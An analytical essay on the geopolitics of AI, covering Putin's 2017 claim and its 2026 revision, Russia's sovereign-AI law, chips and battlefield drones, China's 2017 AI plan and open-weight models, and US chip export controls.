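Putin's remarks on AI were short. In the version that the news site GantNews published, he said AI was the future of all mankind and brought huge opportunities, but also threats that were difficult to foresee. He made the famous claim that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added that it would be better to keep any one "pair of hands" from gaining a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology.

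These remarks are more a warning than a declaration of intent. Putin did not say that Russia would lead, and since he worried publicly about a monopoly, he probably expected somebody else to have it. His offer to share was less generous than it sounds, because Russia shares nuclear technology mainly by building power stations abroad, usually with long contracts for fuel and maintenance, and keeps its weapons to itself.

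Newspapers based their headlines on that one sentence. The Associated Press included the warning about monopoly further down in its report. Fortune's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Putin considered control of AI crucial to global power. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* began with Putin giving students "tips on planetary domination". In 2018 GZERO Media used the sentence as the title of a short item that called AI "this generation's Space Race". The item named the United States and China as the competitors and suggested that Putin probably knew he would not win.

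The sentence also circulated for almost a decade in Pentagon reports and think-tank papers, according to *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary from Pogled.info. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, a recent analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, counts it as part of the Kremlin's "triumphalist rhetoric". That label is strange because the speech never predicted a Russian triumph, but without the rest of the passage, the sentence does read like an announcement that Russia had joined a race and meant to win it.

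### The revision of November 2026

Putin returned to the remark on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference hosted by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. He recalled saying that a country that led in AI would become master of the world. He said the situation had since "changed dramatically", and that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development. To lead, he said, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems working well together, and to reorganise its management, production, economy and social services around that task. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) has the passage in English.

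He also changed his position on monopoly. In 2017 he saw it as a danger, but now he expected AI to spread until it became a public good that was "pointless and impossible to monopolize", as translated by the state news agency TASS.

Russian media gave different accounts of Putin's speech. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he had revised his words. TASS wrote that people had "once believed" the leader in AI would rule the world, which turned Putin's own claim into a general opinion. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) presented the old claim as current in its headline.

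The revision can be read as a judgement about the technology. Capable open-weight models are now easy to get, so having a good model sets a country apart less than it would have in 2017. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), Putin also argued that the best models keep getting more expensive while their commercial success is uncertain, and warned of the risk to banks that lend to such projects. Many people with no stake in Russia's success likewise think that adopting AI matters more than inventing it.

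The revision also suits a country that cannot match its rivals' spending. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told The New York Times that a serious attempt to build a competing model would take several billion dollars or even tens of billions, and that Russian business does not have the money. UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, quotes him. Putin acknowledged that some countries invest far more than Russia but said that Russia's intellectual resources give it a competitive advantage, according to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах*.

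Both readings may be right, but the speech is weak evidence about the technology. Putin had reason to argue that owning the best model guarantees nothing, whether or not that is true. A president whose country owned the best model would be much less likely to say so.

Putin has continued to stress AI's importance since the revision. In April 2026 he said that Russia's sovereignty, and before long its "very existence", depended on keeping up with the pace of global change, of which AI was a central part (Life.ru's *Путин*). In November he gave up the idea that the newest model would be decisive, but he still wants Russia to build its own models.

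### From leadership to sovereignty

Russia adopted its first national AI strategy, which ran to 2030, by presidential decree 490 on 10 October 2019. In November 2023 Putin said the West must not have a monopoly on AI and promised a much more ambitious strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). Russia issued the revised strategy in February 2024.

It names the United States and China as the leading players and does not present Russia as their competitor in frontier research, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It also acknowledges that Russia has limited access to advanced computers and to scientific cooperation with other countries. Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, nevertheless told an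 AI Journey audience that the president wanted Russia to lead the world in both creating and applying AI, according to HSE, a Moscow university.

Bondar lists the strategy's main targets.

| | Starting figure | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| Annual market for AI services | 12 billion rubles (about $150 million) | 60 billion rubles (about $760 million) |
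| Annual corporate investment in AI | 123 billion rubles (about $1.5 billion) | 850 billion rubles (about $11 billion) |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. That is the output of roughly 1,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, depending on how precise the calculations are. The largest American data centres each hold hundreds of thousands of comparable chips, so Russia could meet its national target and still have less compute than a single American company.

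Since 2025 Putin has brought AI policy closer to his own office. In November 2025 he called for a national task force on Russian generative models, which produce text, images or code, and said they were vital to sovereignty (Bryanski (2025), *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). On 26 February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI by decree 116. Its members include senior economic officials and representatives of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, as well as the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. According to the magazine Expert, the commission is to prepare a national action plan and the update of the strategy to 2036 that Putin proposed in November 2026.

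Russia's stated aim is now sovereign AI, which a state can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. Putin's main argument is that Russia must not again face a situation "when someone presses a button and everything stops working", as he said in November, recalling foreign partners who had left. Many Western companies pulled out of Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and their customers lost software, servicing and spare parts. If Russia's economy ran on American models, it could be cut off in the same way.

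Putin also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. His government is concerned, too, that Russian officials use Western chatbots at work. Igor Ashmanov, a Russian technology entrepreneur, told Putin at a meeting in December 2025 that this would leak state secrets, Sokolov reports.

Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers models with at least a billion parameters and defines two privileged categories, described in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it completely. A "national" model may include foreign components with open licences. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres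 inside Russia and pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The check gives developers a reason to censor their models in advance. Sberbank's chatbot, GigaChat, declines to give specific examples of opponents' criticism of Putin because the topic is sensitive, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*. So sovereignty here means state control over Russian users as well as independence from foreign suppliers.

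The law also promotes exports. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said in June that the bank was concentrating on countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but lack the money to develop it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. This is probably the closest Russia has come to keeping Putin's 2017 promise. It resembles the nuclear trade because a customer that relies on Russia for updates and technical support still depends on a foreign supplier.

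Sovereign AI is an odd goal for a race because a country can reach it without overtaking anyone. Vedyakhin compares it to membership of a "nuclear club", in which a country either has its own large language model or does not (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski). Britain and France joined the real nuclear club after the United States and the Soviet Union, and with far fewer weapons, but they still got a deterrent. It is doubtful that a second-rate language model protects a country in the same way, because it may lose its users to a better one, while even a small nuclear arsenal can destroy cities. Many Russian companies use American and Chinese models.

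### Chips, money and people

Sanctions have hit Russia hardest in chips. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, South Korea and Taiwan followed, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying the chips it had made for Russian designers. By 2024 Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92%. The Atlantic Council notes that the figures leave out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. For example, Bondar cites Indian companies that sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia and other high-performance parts.

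Smuggling can supply a few powerful machines. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which runs on Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, all of them banned from export to Russia. Buying enough of these chips for a frontier model is much harder. Russian factories will not be able to replace them soon, since their goal is to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that dates from 2011. In May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. This would make the bank less dependent on the West but more dependent on China, and some Russians are already uneasy about relying on China, according to Mint's *Russia's AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions*.

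Funding is also scarce in Russia. Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Russia spent about 0.94% of its national income on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China.

The war has also driven away many of the people who would build Russia's AI models. Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 information-technology specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, a founder who worked in Russia's technology industry before moving to Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, now runs Nebius, a Netherlands-based company with a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with compute.

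In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres and one that Sberbank was building. Putin then approved a programme to build new data centres in Kuzbass and Yakutia, coal-mining regions far from the front, where old mines could shelter the equipment.

Russia's best-known models are GigaChat and Yandex's Alice. Hardly anyone outside the country uses them, according to Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg article. In late 2025, the top Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. Russia ranked 28th of 36 countries in Stanford University's index of national AI strength.

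Russians disagree about how far behind they are. Industry leaders put the lag at about six months in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Three months later, a government-backed centre at HSE put it at three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The longer estimate deserves more weight, since the centre had no obvious reason to exaggerate and the companies had products to sell. The estimates may also cover different things. Some leading Russian models build on Chinese open-weight ones, so a Russian chatbot can be only months behind while the country's ability to train such a model from scratch is years behind. In November 2026 Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said that the newest GigaChat was approaching the level of leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Even if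 he is right, Russia would be close to China, whose models it borrows from, but not at the front of the field.

The economist Aleksei Kiselev thinks the problem is older than the war. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), he blames weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a small ruling circle that cannot let new companies threaten it. Russian spending on research has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010. He recalls the historian Loren Graham telling a Russian business forum in 2016: "You want the milk without the cow." On this view, lifting sanctions would restore Russia's access to chips but would not produce a Russian company like OpenAI.

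China does not fit this argument well, because it also concentrates power in a few hands and yet has companies close to the frontier. The Soviet Union does not fit well either, since it launched Sputnik despite having almost no property rights. But the Soviet state could assign its best engineers to build one very large rocket, whereas Russia's best engineers can now leave the country and the best chips come from abroad. Kiselev's explanation and the effects of sanctions probably reinforce each other.

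### Drones in Ukraine

Russia has done much better with AI on the battlefield. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* quotes Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying that drones now carry out up to 80% of fire missions in the war, though he has some reason to give a high figure. The study also reports that the Russian military considers its computer vision, the software that interprets images, fairly mature, while its work on language is still experimental.

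Most of these systems only keep a drone on target when the enemy jams its pilot's radio signal, which often happens in the last seconds before impact. With the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, the operator picks a target and the onboard computer then steers towards that patch of the image, even if the link fails. The software only follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, so it cannot tell a tank from a lorry. This crude method works well enough for a weapon that initially cost about $300. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched some 2,200 of the improved Molniya-2, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

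The V2U drone goes much further. It navigates with its own sensors instead of satellites, and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer searches for and selects targets. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had a modem for contact with an operator, but those from October and November had no means of communication, so there was no link to jam. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties. The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian examinations of the wreckage, but the missing modem is hard to explain unless the drone operates autonomously.

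Other Russian claims have not held up. The manufacturer Kronshtadt began promoting swarms of cooperating drones in 2021. Bondar found no sign that it had ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages, and the state paid for mass production only after it had proved effective at the front.

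Russia's successful weapons are not sovereign in Putin's sense either. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a database of parts from recovered Russian weapons, in which Bondar counted 705 drone components relevant to AI. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the components. This is compatible with China's 92% share of chip imports, because trade figures record where a shipment came from. An American chip that reaches Russia through Hong Kong counts as American in Bondar's analysis and Chinese in the trade figures.

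The sanctions that hold back GigaChat do much less to limit Russia's use of AI in drones. A drone needs only one small, commercially available computer, and smugglers can move thousands of those more easily than the equipment for a data centre. Developers can build the drone's software on free foreign models, such as YOLO for recognising objects. The war also gives Russia training data that rivals outside it cannot buy. In 2025 the Russian military began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and the results of strikes, partly to train its models.

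Putin also said in Yaroslavl that future wars would be fought by drones, and that when one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender", according to the Associated Press. He was largely right about the importance of drones. But after nearly five years of war, neither Russia nor Ukraine has surrendered because it ran out of drones, since both can replace their losses quickly. Drones have made Russia's army more dangerous without giving it anything like a decisive advantage over Ukraine, a much smaller country.

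### Contender, follower or specialist

Russia is not a contender in frontier AI. Kiselev treats this as a failure, while Bondar describes it as a pragmatic decision to concentrate on applications. Both descriptions fit, since the government was short of chips, money and engineers and had few other options.

Russia follows other countries in general-purpose AI models and depends on them. Its military use of AI is a strength, but a specialised one that relies on foreign components and on conditions peculiar to the war in Ukraine. Other governments can learn a good deal from it about what cheap autonomous systems can do on a battlefield, but very little about who will build the most capable models.

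Russia is mostly not racing the United States and China, if a race means a contest towards the same finish line. Its government wants models that foreigners cannot switch off and weapons that can get past Ukrainian jamming, and it could achieve both without catching up with either country. Better Chinese open-weight models would help with both aims but would do little to close the gap, because every other country could download them on the same day.

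## China's 2017 AI plan and what followed

Six weeks before Putin spoke to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan for the country to lead in AI by 2030. Russia never had much prospect of leading, but China did. Many Americans still treat the plan as proof that China entered a race in 2017. The text supports part of that reading, but most of what China has done since fits it poorly.

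### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, was a program for playing Go, a board game that began in China more than two thousand years ago. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his time, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017).

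Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that AlphaGo had been a "Sputnik moment" for officials. Writers have repeated the remark since, but they disagree about which match it referred to. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) connects it with Lee's defeat, Axios with Ke's, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) with both, although all three rely on the same Times article.

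Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo in May 2017 probably came too late to have prompted the national plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in a book extract published by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. But the State Council had finished the text by 8 July, and six weeks is very little time to draft industrial targets for three separate years and agree them with the ministries. The government had also made AI a priority before the match. A 2016 plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for the central government, and in February 2017 the government added a programme called "AI 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects, a status that brings substantial funding.

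Lee's defeat could have influenced both of those decisions, but some of the planning predates it. Chinese officials wrote the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016, which CSET has translated, to carry out a State Council policy from 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee.

Companies and cities were also pursuing AI on their own. Ding notes that Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* describes the government as taking advantage of private development that was already well under way. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reports that as many as 120 students came to a machine-learning course capped at 60 at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

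AlphaGo probably raised the priority the Chinese government already gave AI, much as Sputnik did for existing American programmes. But unlike AlphaGo, which could only play Go, Sputnik came with a military threat, because its rocket could also carry a warhead. The spending also differed, although some people compared China's AI megaprojects with Apollo, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The AI megaproject spent only about $300 million, a tiny fraction of Apollo's cost, and spread it over dozens of small research projects, according to *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

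### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Ding's index, a rough first estimate, gave China 17% of the world's AI capability and the United States 33%. China led only in access to data. For the two countries to score equally, data would have needed more than four times the weight of chips, research or the commercial sector.

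The plan had three stages. China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, have some world-leading technologies and applications by 2025, and be world-leading in theory, technology and applications in general by 2030. Each stage had output targets in yuan.

| To exceed by | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
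| 2030 | 1 trillion (about $150 billion) | 10 trillion (about $1.5 trillion) |

By one market-research estimate, the core industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years to meet its first target. But Ding warns that the line between core and related industries is unclear. Officials can count a smart car or a wearable device in more than one way, so the figures are a poor measure of who is ahead. They are more useful as a guide to what the planners wanted. The planners aimed for related industries roughly seven to twelve times as large as the core, so they expected most of the gain to come from using AI to make and sell other things.

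Translations of China's goal for 2030 differ on one word. DigiChina translates the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Axios uses "premier". *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), in the state newspaper China Daily, uses "one of the major" centres. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant. The difference matters because only one country can be the main centre, while China could become a major one alongside the United States.

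The rest of the text tends to support the more ambitious reading, since it also includes the goal of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. But the plan defines leadership as having the best research, the strongest companies and influence over technical standards. The State Council did not describe a lead that would let China dictate to other countries, the kind of power Johnson had promised from space and Putin feared from AI.

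The State Council expected some benefits from AI that had nothing to do with foreign rivals. China's population was ageing and its old sources of growth were weakening, and the council expected AI to help with both. It also wanted systems that could detect changes in what groups of people were thinking, and it called AI's role in keeping society stable "irreplaceable". A government can gain that kind of power over its citizens without leading other countries in AI.

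Although its military passages are short, the plan made integrating AI with the economy, society and national defence its main line of work. It also listed defence among the fields in which AI should be in wide use by 2025. One of its six main tasks was civil–military integration, in which civilian and military bodies share research and facilities. As part of this task, the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and equipment. The armed forces have since adopted the goal of "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts call such capabilities a focal point of competition between major powers, according to He and Heeks.

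### How Washington read it

Three days after the plan appeared, Axios ran the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." CSIS and the consultancy Booz Allen then published a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's 2026 account, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

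American businesses also found the plan useful in making their case to the government. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors cited China when they asked for a larger military AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

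The American reading had some basis, because the State Council had written about competition, first-mover advantage and defence. But it mistook an industrial policy for a programme to build one decisive machine. The plan does include research into systems whose learning and reasoning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this is one topic in a very long list that also covers pensions, farming and polar robots. The American reading may also have had some influence in Beijing. Ding found that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a particular point of reference, which suggests that each government was partly reacting to the other.

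### "AI Plus" and robots

China's main AI policy today is "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in 2024, and the State Council set out the policy in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The target for adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) is more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy also aims for China to move fully into an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

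These targets concern how widely AI is used, and a country could meet them all with cheap, good enough models without overtaking anyone. The State Council did not define adoption precisely, so officials may find the percentages as easy to meet as the earlier output figures. The policy document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, Transformer reports, and none of those gave its inventor lasting control over other countries.

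China had a robotics plan before its 2017 AI plan. Issued in April 2016, it set a goal of making 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Factories give robot makers customers and data, and robots suit a country with a shrinking workforce.

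Robotics also matters to Chinese ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The usual view in Silicon Valley is that AGI will come from training language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, doubt this and argue that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. China has many robots and fewer chips, so it may have chosen a better route if they are right, but if they are wrong it has spread its effort over a technology that will be useful in factories and will not bring it to AGI first.

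### Chips and open-weight models

The shortage of high-end chips that the State Council admitted in 2017 is still China's main weakness, and American export controls have made it worse. The government set up its first large investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and a third round added about $47 billion. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China gained more than a million AI chips in 2024. However, they were scattered among small data centres, and many stood idle. One ministry, in its programme for "AGI", asked for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

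China has had much more success with open-weight models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that openness was among the four basic principles of the 2017 plan, and that by 2025 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the world standard for open models. They add that this pushed American companies, including OpenAI, to reconsider how much they release.

Giving models away makes sense for a country in second place. Developers around the world improve them and build products on them, which costs Chinese companies little and makes it harder for American rivals to charge high prices. The government gains some goodwill, and perhaps some influence, because Chinese models often avoid subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. Giving models away makes much less sense for a country that expects its next model to bring a decisive advantage, because its rivals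 could use that model too.

American companies have used these models too, including Airbnb and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. The models are cheap, and companies can adapt them to their own needs.

An American company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it on its own machines. People in China cannot switch it off and may not be able to see the data. The company therefore avoids the risk that worries Putin, which is that a foreign supplier could cut off service. The remaining risks are a hidden flaw or bias in the model and a habit of relying on Chinese developers for the next version. Both are stronger reasons for caution in a power station or a defence contract than on a site for booking holiday homes. Companies in the country with the best models evidently do not always want the best model, which suggests that the contest is not only about the frontier.

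### Proposals for global governance

China has presented itself abroad as wanting to share AI and agree rules for it. In February 2025 leading Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched an association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance that included common technical standards, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

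These proposals also serve Chinese interests, since companies usually find it easy to meet standards their own country helped write, and developing countries that adopt Chinese models will need Chinese support. But the proposals would be an odd priority for a government that expected to win outright control of the technology. Beijing has also been willing to slow its companies down at home. Baidu showed a first version of its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public.

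### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that China is not racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he accepts that the United States and China compete in AI. But he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He also fears that if American leaders act on this story, China may decide that it has to start racing.

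Part of the argument is about the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can equally mean "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for its development in the spring of 2023, foreigners could read this as a commitment to machines that match human beings. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained that the term meant systems able to do many tasks instead of one. According to the newsletter High Capacity, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" at a special Politburo session in 2025 but did not mention AGI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the party's science commission, has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition".

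The leaders of several Chinese AI companies, by contrast, describe AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal in early 2025, and that September he told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

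Some of this talk of AGI is marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles, and treats the term there as a business buzzword. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that nobody knows how to reach AGI yet. Companies' budgets are harder to dismiss. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. But that is roughly $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon and Microsoft each invested more than $75 billion in 2024.

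The case that China is racing has become somewhat stronger since then. In April 2025, Xi told the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI" (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*). Two months earlier, Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, had called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The five-year plan that China released in March 2026, the country's most important planning document, now includes a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. The phrase is cautious, and Transformer takes it as a sign that Beijing has not settled on any particular approach.

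Another reason for doubt is that China's leaders could be as secretive as the Soviet government was about its Moon programme. But a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, and its power lines, would be hard to hide from satellites. China has run crash programmes before, including the one that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. ChinaTalk found in 2025 that Xi praised this tradition in general terms but had not applied it to AGI, and Transformer found no concerted effort in 2026 to pool the country's compute. The absence of such an effort is better evidence of China's intentions than a vice premier's statements, but it is not conclusive, because a government that could not get enough good chips would have little to pool.

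The sceptical works are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the research on which Transformer's account is based, and Rendall and colleagues cite him repeatedly. ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic and reached a similar conclusion. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, above all on government policy, but warned that a shift in tone combined with a concentration of resources would change that assessment, and by late 2026 the tone had shifted a little.

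People who say that China is not racing usually mean that its government has no project to build superintelligence, which is also true of the American government. Companies do the work in both countries, and some of the leading ones in both say that they want AGI. The countries differ mainly in money, chips and how many officials believe that AGI is near. If company efforts count as racing, Chinese companies are racing too, with far fewer resources and with government support given for other reasons.

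Applying the three conditions gives a clearer answer for the state than for the companies. China's planners see a prize in AI, but they expect most of it to come from adoption, and their companies share part of it with everyone by publishing model weights. There is no agreed finish line. Like Kennedy's promise, the 2017 plan has a deadline, but nobody will be able to tell at the end of 2030 whether China has become the world's "main" AI centre. AGI would not be a much better finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it would be a changing set of technologies that rivals could copy.

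The two governments also have different goals, at least when Americans define theirs as superintelligence, but their goals are closer when the aim is to win customers. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China wants other countries to build on its open models. It is a serious competitor for those users, and already has some in the United States.

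## American controls on chip exports to China

The United States can slow China's AI development by refusing to sell it chips. Neither side had this option in the space race, because each built its own rockets. Chinese laboratories still train most of their flagship models on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales of the best of those chips to China through export controls, which either require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad or forbid the sale.

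Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, along with nearly all the other advanced AI chips in the world. To print the finest patterns, TSMC uses machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, that work with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw very small features. No other company sells such machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

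To make these chips on its own, a country would have to replace all three companies and many of their suppliers. Chinese factories can partly make up for having older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, although it matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and energy.

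The United States can restrict exports of chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses.

### How officials score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The bureau explained its reasons more fully a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and that such models could improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems.

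To decide which chips need a licence, officials give each one a score called total processing performance, or TPP. They multiply the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it works on. The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. According to Nvidia's published figures, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, which gives the same score.

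The threshold is a processing performance score of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores only 4% above that, so officials seem to have set the threshold to cover the A100 and all more powerful chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
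| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The first rule did not cover the A800 and H800 because of its second test, which limited the rule to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The test made some sense, since developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Nvidia responded by making versions of the A100 and H100 for China that did arithmetic just as fast but had slower connections. Slow connections leave chips waiting for one another, but good programmers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained the model behind its 2025 breakthrough on H800s.

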